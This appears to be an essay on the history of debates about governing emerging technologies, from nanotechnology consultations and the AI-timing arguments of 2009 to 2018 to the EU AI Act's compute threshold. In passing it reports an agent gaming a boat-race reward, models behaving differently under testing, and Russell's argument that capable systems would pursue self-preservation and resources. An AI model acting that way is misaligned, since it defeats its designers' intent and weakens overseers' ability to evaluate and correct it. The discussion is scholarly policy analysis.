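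One British exercise did affect a decision. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds university research, consulted the public before choosing which medical uses of nanotechnology to support. Participants favoured devices that would help people prevent illness or detect it early. They were less enthusiastic about devices that would diagnose and treat a patient automatically, and the council adjusted its funding call to reflect these views. The question was narrow, but the council had money to spend and had not yet decided how to spend it, which is unusual in such consultations.

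### Does balanced information bring people together?

Early surveys seemed to show that people liked nanotechnology more as they got to know it. At a 2005 National Research Council workshop, the science communication researcher Dietram Scheufele described a 2004 national survey of 706 Americans. According to the Council's account, people who had already heard of nanotechnology were more likely to support it but saw no less risk in it. The difference came from following science news more closely, which at the time mostly covered benefits, rather than from knowing more facts. Respondents worried most about losing privacy and least about self-replicating robots, Joy's most famous danger, even two years after *Prey*.

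A survey cannot show whether information makes people favour nanotechnology or whether people who already like technology look for information about it. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and colleagues separated these two explanations in an experiment published in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2009. They first measured the cultural values of a large national sample of Americans, on a range from "hierarchical individualists", who respect authority and dislike interference with business, to "egalitarian communitarians", who distrust business and want society to look after its members. They then randomly chose some people to read a short, balanced account of nanotechnology's possible benefits and risks, while the others got only a brief description of what it was.

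Among people who did not read the balanced account, about 60% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits of nanotechnology would outweigh the risks. Among those who read it, the figure was more than 80% for hierarchical individualists and less than a quarter for egalitarian communitarians. People interpreted the same text in ways that suited their values. The experiment also did not support the idea that information makes the public as a whole more favourable to nanotechnology.

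This result is a serious warning for anyone who hopes that early debate will produce agreement as long as people are given balanced facts. But the participants read the text once, alone, and answered immediately. They could not ask an expert questions or hear from someone who disagreed. The large division that the experiment suggested also did not appear in American politics. Most people continued to pay little attention to nanotechnology, and no party made it a cause. The experiment is better evidence of how quickly people can divide over a new subject than of whether they will divide when politicians, campaigns and news coverage give them no reason to.

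### The National Citizens' Technology Forum

The forum of March 2008 gave people much more time, and it used the kind of citizens' panel that Congress had written into the 2003 Act. The Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University organised it with partners in other states. The center was one of two that the National Science Foundation had set up to study the social side of the field. Crow, by then the university's president, had brought his and Sarewitz's ideas there.

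The forum adapted the consensus conference, a Danish method in which lay people question experts and write a joint report. Its 74 participants formed panels at six places across the country. Each panel met in person for a weekend at the beginning and another at the end, and in between, participants from all the panels talked online with each other and with experts. They considered how nanotechnology, combined with biology, computing and brain science, might enhance human abilities. The forum was therefore the nearest thing to a response to the Act's clause on intelligence, although it dealt with improving people rather than building superhuman machines.

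The panels wrote detailed recommendations, although most participants had barely heard of the subject beforehand. They generally preferred treating disease to enhancing healthy people, wanted fair access to the results, and doubted that existing regulators could cope. The share of participants who expected the benefits of enhancement to at least equal the risks fell from about four-fifths before the discussions to about two-thirds afterwards.

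Kahan's readers had moved in opposite directions, while the forum's participants moved towards caution on average and most stayed hopeful. The two results do not contradict each other, because the forum did not randomly assign people to talk or not to talk, and its participants had volunteered for a month of work. The forum shows that lay people can deliberate about a technology that hardly exists, but not that the rest of the public would accept their conclusions. Jane Macoubrie, another speaker at the 2005 workshop, had studied such forums and argued that citizens needed a real role in policymaking. The 2008 panels did not get one, and no agency had promised to act on their recommendations or even to answer them.

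### From nanobots to nanoparticles

Gray goo made the debate famous, but governments later regulated a different danger. By 2004 even Drexler had moved away from gray goo. He and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that a factory could build things atom by atom without any machine able to copy itself in the wild, so nobody would have a practical reason to make such a machine. In 2006 the National Research Council's committee concluded that calculations alone could not reliably predict what atom-by-atom manufacturing might eventually achieve, and it called for experiments.

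Toxicologists made faster progress on particles because they had materials to test. In separate studies that the National Research Council summarises, Lam's and Warheit's teams put carbon nanotubes into the lungs of mice and rats. Both found toxic effects unlike those of carbon black, an ordinary soot-like powder. Regulators therefore could not assume a material was safe just because a familiar one had the same chemistry. Yet toxicology papers on incidental ultrafine particles outnumbered those on engineered nanomaterials by about 100 to 1.

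US chemicals law was badly suited to the problem. It requires companies to notify the EPA about new chemicals, which it defines by molecular identity. In 2008 the agency decided that size alone did not make a substance new. It also asked companies to report voluntarily what they were making, and about 30 did so in the first year. It did not issue a general rule compelling them to report until 2017, almost 14 years after the House hearing. The European Union moved sooner on cosmetics, passing a regulation in 2009 that required manufacturers to notify officials about many nanomaterials and, from 2013, to mark them "nano" in the list of ingredients.

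The early debate recognized this danger. Colvin was studying it before the 2003 hearing, and the committee's staff called it one of the more salient concerns. The fame of gray goo may even have helped by drawing attention to the field. But although governments identified the right problem early, they took a decade or more to do much about it.

### Was the debate useful?

The debate added knowledge, mostly about particles. It also gave people good reasons to worry less about gray goo, although scientists might have found those reasons by arguing among themselves. Toxicologists already studied the fine particles in diesel exhaust and would probably have studied manufactured ones eventually. The Act and the public discussion most likely brought that work forward by some years.

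The institutional gains are easier to see. Besides the two centers for the study of nanotechnology in society, the US government set up a research center on workers' exposure and a laboratory that tests the particles used in cancer drugs. In 2005 the initiative's director, Clayton Teague, reported $38.5 million for health and safety research and $42.6 million for ethical and legal issues and public communication, together 8% of federal nanotechnology spending. This was more than the 5% Sherman had failed to get, but he had wanted all of it for societal and ethical research. Richard Denison of the campaign group Environmental Defense told the same workshop that risk research alone needed at least $100 million a year.

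The rules have a mixed record. Definitions based on a size range of 1 to 100 nanometres have lasted fairly well, because anyone with the right microscope can apply them to materials invented later. The American clause on AI also remained law, but nobody used it.

The public debate did some harm, but it was limited. France held a national public debate in 2009 and 2010, and opponents who thought the government had already made up its mind disrupted so many meetings that the organisers had to change the format. In Mexico in 2011, a group that admired Kaczynski sent a parcel bomb that injured two academics, and cited gray goo among its reasons. One tiny violent group is weak evidence about debate in general, but the attack shows that warnings about extinction can reach people they were not meant for. Early debate did not stop nanotechnology research anywhere, although supporters of the technology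 had feared it would.

### What carries over to AI

Nanotechnology cannot show whether early debate protects people from a technology as dangerous as Joy feared, because self-replicating machines never arrived. If human-level AI does arrive, the dramatic danger may turn out to be real, and a government that turned to more ordinary harms, as happened with nanotechnology, could be making a mistake.

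Researchers who test AI also lack the toxicologists' advantage of studying a material that stays the same. A 2004 result about a nanotube still applies to that material today, but AI developers replace their models within months, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Regulators could extend decades-old laws on chemicals, cosmetics and worker safety to nanoparticles, but no comparable body of law existed for general-purpose AI.

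Some lessons hold despite these differences. Research on a technology's social effects needs its own budget and reviewers who understand the subject, or it may lose out to other work, as it did in 2001. A legal duty to consider something achieves nothing unless a particular office must report on it by a set date. Voluntary reporting leaves regulators ignorant of most of what companies are doing. A citizens' panel is worth holding when someone with a decision to make has agreed to listen, as the British research council had. Finding out whether people divide over AI as Kahan's readers did over nanotechnology would take opinion studies of AI itself.

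Congress could attach conditions to nanotechnology research because the federal government funded much of it. Private companies fund most of the research on the strongest AI systems, so a government that wants the same influence has to negotiate with those companies or pass a binding law.

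## The argument over timing returns, 2009 to 2018

While governments debated nanotechnology, most AI researchers left the long-term future of their field to novelists and futurists. They returned to the subject in 2008, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society in the field. He asked a panel of researchers how AI might affect society in the long run, and whether the field should draw up guidelines or policies for machines that act on their own.

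### The AAAI panel

AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members. They talked by email and telephone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported that the panel doubted there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or a large-scale loss of human control over AI. One subgroup wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely these outcomes were and to turn attention to nearer problems.

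The panel still wanted research into better ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Some members also wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion, so that technical work could show how likely one was. This was hard to reconcile with the plan to reassure the public, which meant calling a risk unlikely before anyone had defined it well enough to estimate.

The panel chose its nearer-term problems well. Members discussed liability for autonomous systems' mistakes, machines that seem to care about people but feel nothing, and malicious software that learns about its victims. The chairs knew of no criminals using AI in this last way, but they wanted research on defences to begin before there was evidence of it. By 2026 criminals were using AI to imitate the voices of people's relatives, and companies were selling chatbots as companions.

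The panel's lack of urgency lasted about five years. In slides for a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the general feeling in 2009 was that AI needed careful study but no immediate action, and that warnings from outside the field were alarmist. By 2014, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. The neural networks that made this possible used core ideas from the mid-1980s, which had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman noted that the field had not predicted this, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. The panel was right that nobody needed emergency measures in 2009, but its members' confidence about the distant future looks less impressive given that the field could not foresee a change only about three years away.

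The panel also led to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a project hosted by Stanford University and meant to publish reports for a century. In a paper of the same name, Horvitz (2014) traces the project to the AAAI study.

### Vardi returns to Joy's question

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, discussed Joy's essay in January 2012 in Communications of the ACM, the computing magazine he edited. He wrote that people had mostly ignored the essay, but that Joy's question "deserves not to be ignored". Vardi exaggerated the neglect, since Joy had filled a hall at Stanford and the essay had been summarised for Congress, but people had mostly ignored its warning about intelligent machines.

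Vardi based his case on the field's record. In 1965 Herbert Simon had predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years. Simon was wrong about the date, but after 50 years of steady progress Vardi thought the rest of the prediction might be right. IBM's program Watson had just beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

Vardi mostly discussed jobs, which Joy had said little about. He cited the technologist Jaron Lanier, who expected that before long it would be inconceivable to have a person drive a truck or cab. In 2026 driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but people still drive most trucks and cabs. This shift from extinction to employment made the question easier to study, because economists can count jobs long before anyone builds human-level AI.

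### The case that concern was premature

The argument reached a wide public in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk voiced similar fears. That November the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, answered with an essay called *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* quotes it at length. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit in Berkeley concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.)

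Brooks advised people worried about AI to relax. He thought they had mistaken real progress in one part of AI for progress towards a machine with intentions of its own. He did not expect faster computers to close the gap, and he compared the problem to flight. People had flown winged machines for over a century, but researchers had only recently got one to land on a branch as a bird does, by working out the mathematics of stalling. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, the next thirty years would bring AI with "the intentionality of a lizard".

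Brooks was wrong about computing power, which did much to improve language models over the following decade. Robots improved more slowly and still handle unfamiliar objects badly in 2026, so his comparison with flight holds up better for them. His forecast about the lizard is hard to check because there is no agreed test for intentionality. But programs that write working software can do a great deal that lizards can't, even if they lack intentionality.

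Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu and a former member of the AAAI panel, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He also argued that nobody had landed on Mars yet, so he could not see how to work on the problem productively. This is a better argument than the one people usually remember, that the problem was far off.

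The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, later replied that humanity was more like a species preparing to move to Mars without considering what it would breathe. Ng's better point was a reasonable description of 2005, but it was nearly out of date when he made it. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets, and never finished the race. This was a small, harmless case of a machine doing what its designers rewarded instead of what they wanted, and researchers could study it with the systems they had.

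In 2016 Oren Etzioni, another member of the panel and the head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the AAAI when they expected superintelligence, using Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that he had asked when superintelligence would come, not whether anyone should worry about it. Someone who expects a dangerous machine in 30 years can still want research to start now.

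Etzioni thought alarm about superintelligence was premature, but he supported rules for existing AI. In the *New York Times* in 2017, he proposed that AI systems should obey the laws that apply to the people who operate them, disclose that they are not human, and keep confidential information private unless its source approves. California passed a narrow law on disclosure in 2018, requiring bots to identify themselves when they try to sell something or influence a vote.

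### Two reports of 2016

The Stanford project published its first report in September 2016. Its panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, according to an extract from the *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*. Nobody had developed machines with self-sustaining long-term goals and intent, and the panel thought nobody was likely to in the near future. But it wanted governments to acquire technical expertise in AI, and it supported more research on fairness, security, privacy and social effects. It objected to regulating "AI" as a single thing because the term has no clear definition and the risks differ between uses.

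The White House followed in October with *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government. The committee agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about it "should have little impact on current policy". Its argument did not depend entirely on the date, because it held that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The committee thought the best way to prepare for the extreme risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and to fund research on the longer-term ones.

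This is one of the better arguments for waiting, because it is about what an official would do differently. In 2016 a law requiring companies to test their models for dangerous abilities would have applied to almost nothing. But the argument holds only while the two sets of policies are the same, so somebody has to notice when they diverge. The committee recognized this and recommended that officials track AI milestones and report on them regularly to senior members of the administration, and that companies warn the government when a milestone was close. McCarthy had proposed neither measure. The administration left office three months after these recommendations, so it had little time to make the practice permanent.

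### Lomasky's objection to debate itself

The broadest objection came in May 2018 from Rachel Lomasky, who worked in machine learning. In *AI May Teach Us Many Lessons… When It Arrives*, published in Cato Unbound, she called it premature to debate or form public policy on AI. She thought general intelligence would come someday but was too far off for anyone to know what form it would take. Even planning for it was futile, she argued, since forecasters had failed to predict the 2016 presidential election on election day. She wanted people to observe how AI affected society before they tried to control it.

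Lomasky also distrusted the people who would write the rules. Members of Congress had just questioned Mark Zuckerberg and shown that they did not understand how Facebook makes money. The criticism is fair, but legislators do not learn about a technology by waiting for it to arrive. Those who do not understand it need more discussion and expert staff before they legislate, as the Stanford panel had recommended.

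Her technical expectations soon became outdated. She described therapy programs, 50 years after Weizenbaum's ELIZA, as little more than toys, and thought AI systems would probably specialise in what they were good at. OpenAI published its first GPT model the following month. Later GPT models can each do many kinds of task, and large numbers of people now confide in them.

Ryan Calo, a law professor who wrote for the same issue, thought the questions that a genuine AI might raise were at least a century away. Like Etzioni, he wanted a different debate, in his case about the decisions that algorithms were already making.

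Some people who doubted that human-level AI was near still wanted to discuss it. In *The AI Debate Must Stay Grounded in Reality* (2017), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asked whether talk of superintelligence might discredit work on present problems. He was quite sceptical that human-level AI would arrive soon, but he thought the people who worried about it should be included in the debate. Researchers who were very optimistic about what AI could do had produced some of the most surprising recent results, and they might see the medium term more clearly even if they were wrong about human-level AI. He also wanted researchers who disliked speculation to stay in the discussion, because without them it would lose touch with the facts.

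### The replies

MIRI had answered the objection that concern was premature before most of these people raised it. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) conceded, in the "Is Concern Premature?" section of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that nobody knew how to build human-level AI, so nobody could be confident it would arrive within a few decades. But they argued that past failures did not guarantee future ones, and that researchers now had much larger datasets, faster hardware and more money than their predecessors. Given the stakes, it seemed best to them to allow for AI arriving in the medium term.

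They agreed with Joy's critics about restraint. They thought a restrictive global treaty would be hard to enforce because AI promised large benefits and an advantage over competitors. They also partly agreed with McCarthy, because they expected it to become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as advanced AI came closer. They therefore favored early work whose benefits would compound over time, such as models of the risks, better forecasting and ways to cooperate internationally.

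Their main technical proposal shows how early research can go wrong. They hoped for strong guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, and pointed out that someone inspecting the chess program Deep Blue might find that it searches for winning positions. This works when programmers have written the goal into the code, but nobody can read a goal off the billions of numbers that make up a trained language model. Much of the early theory was therefore about a kind of machine that did not become the leading one. The work on forecasting and on racing between countries has lasted better because it did not depend on how the AI was designed.

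By the time of the reply to Brooks, MIRI had a sharper argument about timing, which was that a safe version of human-level AI may take longer to develop than an unsafe one. If the unsafe version is 200 years away and the safe one 250, people who start today are already 50 years late. MIRI also pointed out that Bostrom did not expect human-level AI especially soon. In a 2013 survey, the median estimates from highly cited AI researchers were a 10% chance that AI would be able to do most human professions by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050. Bostrom thought they gave too little weight to late dates. No such system had appeared by the end of 2024, as a researcher who gave it a 10% chance would have expected.

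Russell, in a reply that MIRI reproduces, argued that the danger does not depend on consciousness or malice. If a system can influence *n* quantities but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because it loses nothing by doing so. For example, a program that plans deliveries for speed alone will cut the drivers' rest to nothing. Russell also expected a capable system to preserve itself and acquire resources as means to its task. Wiener had raised this concern about purposes in 1960, and Russell now stated it precisely enough for researchers to work on.

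Russell also liked to tell the story of Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power the day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. It is a good reason to distrust an expert who says "never", but it is only one case, and someone had to collect predictions to find out how often experts are wrong in this way.

### What past predictions show

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a database of 257 AI predictions that two other researchers had gathered from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these 95 to a single median date and compared them.

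*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) found that predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years excluding dates beyond 2100, and showed no sign of converging. Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made, and those whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern. The paper found no support for the folk theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

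Armstrong and Sotala also claimed, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked no different from other people's, and this result became well known. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data had no column for experts. They had apparently used a column that recorded how a person reached the prediction, and Rodney Brooks and Ray Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

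Armstrong then sorted the predictions by type of author. Among people trying to build human-level AI, 54% predicted it would arrive in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers. Only 8% of the first group put it more than 75 years away, compared with 23% of the second. The samples are small, but they suggest that people who choose to work on human-level AI are the most optimistic about how soon it will arrive.

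People who publish predictions may also be unrepresentative of their field, so a collection of published forecasts can make it look as if the field expected human-level AI sooner than it did. The database seems to have counted the 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, most of whom expected to wait at least 50 years, as one prediction.

Armstrong and colleagues explained why human-level AI is so hard to forecast. Experts judge well when they get quick feedback on repeated, similar problems, and forecasters of human-level AI get almost none. The date also depends on whether the field needs more effort, which managers can estimate fairly well, or new ideas, whose timing nobody can predict.

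Their case studies show the danger of trusting credentials too much. McCarthy and his colleagues, who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field, were as well qualified as anyone in the world, and they badly underestimated the problem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism would fade. He also compared AI to alchemy and ridiculed the researchers he criticised. The historian Daniel Crevier thought they might have acted on some of his points much earlier if he had been less aggressive.

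Brooks cited the 2012 study as evidence that everyone was guessing, then told people to relax because human-level AI was so far away. Sotala objected in a comment on the essay that if nobody knows the date, nobody should be confident that it is late. He was right, because the study gives no reason to believe any particular date, including a distant one. The habit of predicting AI in about 20 years also doesn't mean that such a prediction must always fail. Anyone who made it in 2010 was predicting AI in about 2030, which many forecasters in 2026 consider late.

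### A fire without an alarm

In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that even if experts cannot say when human-level AI will come, a government should not wait until it is obviously close. He began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He expected no event to do the same for AI.

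He also argued that a breakthrough can feel distant even to the people about to make it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi thought in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was very unlikely, three years before he built the first reactor.

One of Yudkowsky's examples can now be checked. At a conference in 2017, he asked a panel of eminent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them chose Winograd schemas, which are sentences that a program can interpret only with some common sense. In an example from Selman's slides, a large ball crashes through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam, and the program must decide whether "it" means the ball or the table. Programs were getting 50% to 60% of these right, and the panellist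 did not expect them to reach 80% to 90% in that time. The forecast was narrowly correct, because programs reached about 90% in the summer of 2019, a few months after the two years had ended.

Yudkowsky overstated his case in one respect, because a single event can change what people feel able to say. Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, many researchers and politicians were taking the subject seriously in public. But the release did not produce agreement about how close human-level AI was, and METR's report of November 2026, which led several forecasters to move their dates to 2027, has not persuaded the sceptics. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add that even a disaster might lead people to the wrong response. If a terrorist used AI to start a plague, companies could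 argue that they had to hurry and build an AI for defence. Yudkowsky and Soares think a disaster would lead people to stop the AI race only if those people had already begun to worry about superintelligence.

### Szilard and the secrecy of fission

Both sides looked for precedents, and MIRI commissioned Katja Grace to check two popular ones. The first was Szilard's attempt to keep the atomic bomb from Hitler.

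Szilard applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, 11 years before the first bomb and more than four years before anyone discovered fission. According to Grace's account, quoted in AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), the British War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936 after he wrote that the process could lead to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". Other scientists took little interest for at least five years. Szilard had reason to worry before they did partly because he had read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel in which H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs. Wells got the physics wrong, since his bombs burned indefinitely, but the novel gave Szilard an idea of what a chain reaction would mean.

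The patent achieved little. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), it is not clear whether Szilard wanted to hide the technology or interest the military in it, but he did neither. He did better after the discovery of fission in late 1938, when he and a few colleagues persuaded many physicists and journal editors to withhold sensitive results. But in 1939 the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases, and its publication led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

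Even his most famous success is doubtful. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* repeats the usual account that the letter he persuaded Einstein to sign in August 1939 eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Grace found that the letter alerted Roosevelt and led to a committee on uranium, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

Szilard's case is good evidence that someone can correctly foresee a technology and its effects a decade ahead, but weaker evidence that foresight lets people control it. Secrecy required every leading laboratory to keep quiet, and one refusal was enough to undo most of his work. But if he had waited until the physics was settled, he would have had no network of colleagues to call on in the months when secrecy could still have worked.

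### Asilomar, 1975

The second precedent was a conference held at the site Horvitz and Selman later chose for their own meeting. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to other DNA, and planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Another scientist objected, and Berg stopped. The following year, researchers learned of a method that made it far easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked for a voluntary pause in some experiments, and scientists everywhere observed it. The conference met in February 1975, ended the pause and recommended safety rules, which the US National Institutes of Health made a condition of funding. Companies followed the rules voluntarily.

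Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that the conference was not a case of acting early, although AI researchers often cite it as one. The experiments were already possible, and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told her that participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away. The organisers deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Scientists around the world condemned him, but no binding international rule had prohibited his work.

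The dangers the participants feared turned out to be almost non-existent, and scientists still disagree about whether they should have known this in 1975. The rules made laboratories safer, where many newcomers had never learned to handle microbes, and officials relaxed the rules as evidence came in. This is a good record for rules written under uncertainty, and Collingridge would have approved of how easy they were to correct.

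Nobody knows whether the rules would have worked if the danger had been real. Grace imagines a laboratory from which dangerous organisms escape about once a month, and better procedures that halve the chance. Those procedures would halve the problem if the organism caused a stomach ache, but would delay the disaster by only about a month if it destroyed civilisation.

Asilomar partly supports McCarthy, since the biologists waited until they had specific experiments to discuss and then wrote sensible rules within a year. But everyone in their field recognised the warning they received, and the work was done in a few laboratories whose scientists mostly knew each other. In 2009 Horvitz and Selman thought AI was different because it was advancing gradually, even disappointingly. Selman later gave a reason that has held up better. The biologists could physically contain their experiments and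 ban a few of them. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones but would find it much harder to restrict the face recognition and autonomous control that those drones use, because ordinary products need them too. Governments then discussed a ban on such weapons at the United Nations for more than ten years without agreeing on one.

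## AI laws drafted before and after general-purpose models, 2020 to 2026

McCarthy expected people to make better policy for AI once they understood it well enough to build it. The European Union's AI Act is a fair test of this. Officials drafted the first version before most people had heard of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and legislators had to finish the law while millions of people were using such a model.

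### A law about uses

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, prepared its AI proposal over several years, starting in 2018 with a group of 52 experts. Its public consultation in 2020 received 1,215 replies. According to its *Explanatory Memorandum*, which accompanied the proposal, officials considered options ranging from voluntary labels to compulsory rules for all AI, and chose compulsory rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest. An internal board gave their first impact assessment a negative opinion, then approved it in March 2021 after they had revised it substantially.

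The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, published on 21 April 2021, aimed to address the risks of "specific uses of AI" and sorted them into four levels. It would forbid a few uses. Whether a system counted as high-risk depended on its maker's intended purpose. A program for ranking job applicants would need good data, records and human oversight, while a program that used the same technique to sort holiday photographs would need none of these. The EU already regulated lifts, toys and medical devices by purpose, which works because manufacturers know what these products are for.

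Officials also wrote a definition of AI that they hoped was "future proof", and attached a list of programming techniques that the Commission could update. The Commission could add high-risk uses too, but only within areas the law already named. These provisions prepared the law for new techniques and new uses, but not for a product that wasn't built for a particular use.

Such a product already existed. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3 in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. It could translate, answer questions and write passable articles without being trained separately for each task. Yet the proposal contained no specific provisions on general-purpose AI, as the law firm Linklaters points out. A technology's existence helps policymakers only if somebody in government is paying attention to it, and few officials can have tried GPT-3, because OpenAI gave access only to selected users until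 late 2021.

### What ChatGPT exposed

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the weakness of regulating AI by its intended purpose became obvious. Suppose a small company builds a hiring tool on top of a large model. Under the 2021 proposal, the company would have been responsible for the quality of the training data, but it could not see that data. The model's developer could see it but would have had few duties, because it had not intended the model for hiring.

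The member states' governments, which vote on EU laws in the Council, had been arguing about how to regulate general-purpose AI since late 2021. In 2022 the Czech presidency of the Council proposed applying all the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI that people could use for high-risk purposes, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The Council adopted its position on 6 December, six days after ChatGPT appeared. Stibbe's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Generative AI* (2023) describes the passages on general-purpose AI as last-minute amendments, but six days is too short for ChatGPT to have been the main reason for them. The Council largely postponed the problem by exempting general-purpose systems from most of the rules until the Commission had consulted people, studied the effects and decided which duties should apply. Its definition of these systems was broad enough to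 cover ordinary speech recognition.

The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and put duties on the developers of "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, whatever their customers used them for. By October, negotiators seemed close to agreeing on stricter duties for the most powerful models. Then France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models and asked for codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising AI company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Mistral had not existed when the Commission published its proposal. Legislators saw what the law lacked only once the technology had arrived, and by then there were also companies with a reason to oppose the remedy.

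On 9 December 2023, the negotiators agreed to keep binding rules. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

### The compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic, to train it. A home graphics card that does 100 trillion operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to do that many. Legislators used computing power as a stand-in for danger because it can be measured, and developers can estimate it before training starts. A model can also be placed in the category on other grounds, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls the presumption the most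 concrete. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) expected it to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, since the rest of the definition depends on vaguer ideas such as "significant generality".

The threshold soon became less selective. In July 2024 one model available in the EU had officially crossed it, and outsiders estimated that a few more had, including GPT-4. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 publicly available models were above it by April 2025 and projected 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to raise the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶, and to review it periodically. Raising it would help for a few years at most, because the 2025 paper also projects a median of 81 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, compared with the roughly 30 that were above 10²⁵ in April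 2025.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) explains that the Act counts computation used before release for fine-tuning and for producing synthetic training data. But in September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, OpenAI released a model that gave better answers by computing for longer before replying. The threshold doesn't count this computation because it happens after training. Regulators also depend on the companies' own figures.

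These are real faults, but the Commission can change the number without a new law. The definition of a general-purpose model describes what a model can do instead of how it works, so officials have been able to apply it unchanged to later models. McCarthy was right on this point, since the legislators of 2023 had examples in front of them and wrote a better definition than the officials of 2021 could have.

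### How long the law took

A government's lead time is the time between its decision to act and a rule taking effect. The AI Act's lead time depends on which rule you count. The starting dates below come from the Commission's proposal and European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs. The other dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

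| Rule | Counted from | Applies from | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | Commission's proposal, 21 April 2021 | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Parliament's position, 14 June 2023 | 2 August 2025 | 26 |
| Fines for breaking those duties | Parliament's position, 14 June 2023 | 2 August 2026 | 38 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | Commission's proposal, 21 April 2021 | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
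| AI in products such as toys and lifts | Commission's proposal, 21 April 2021 | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

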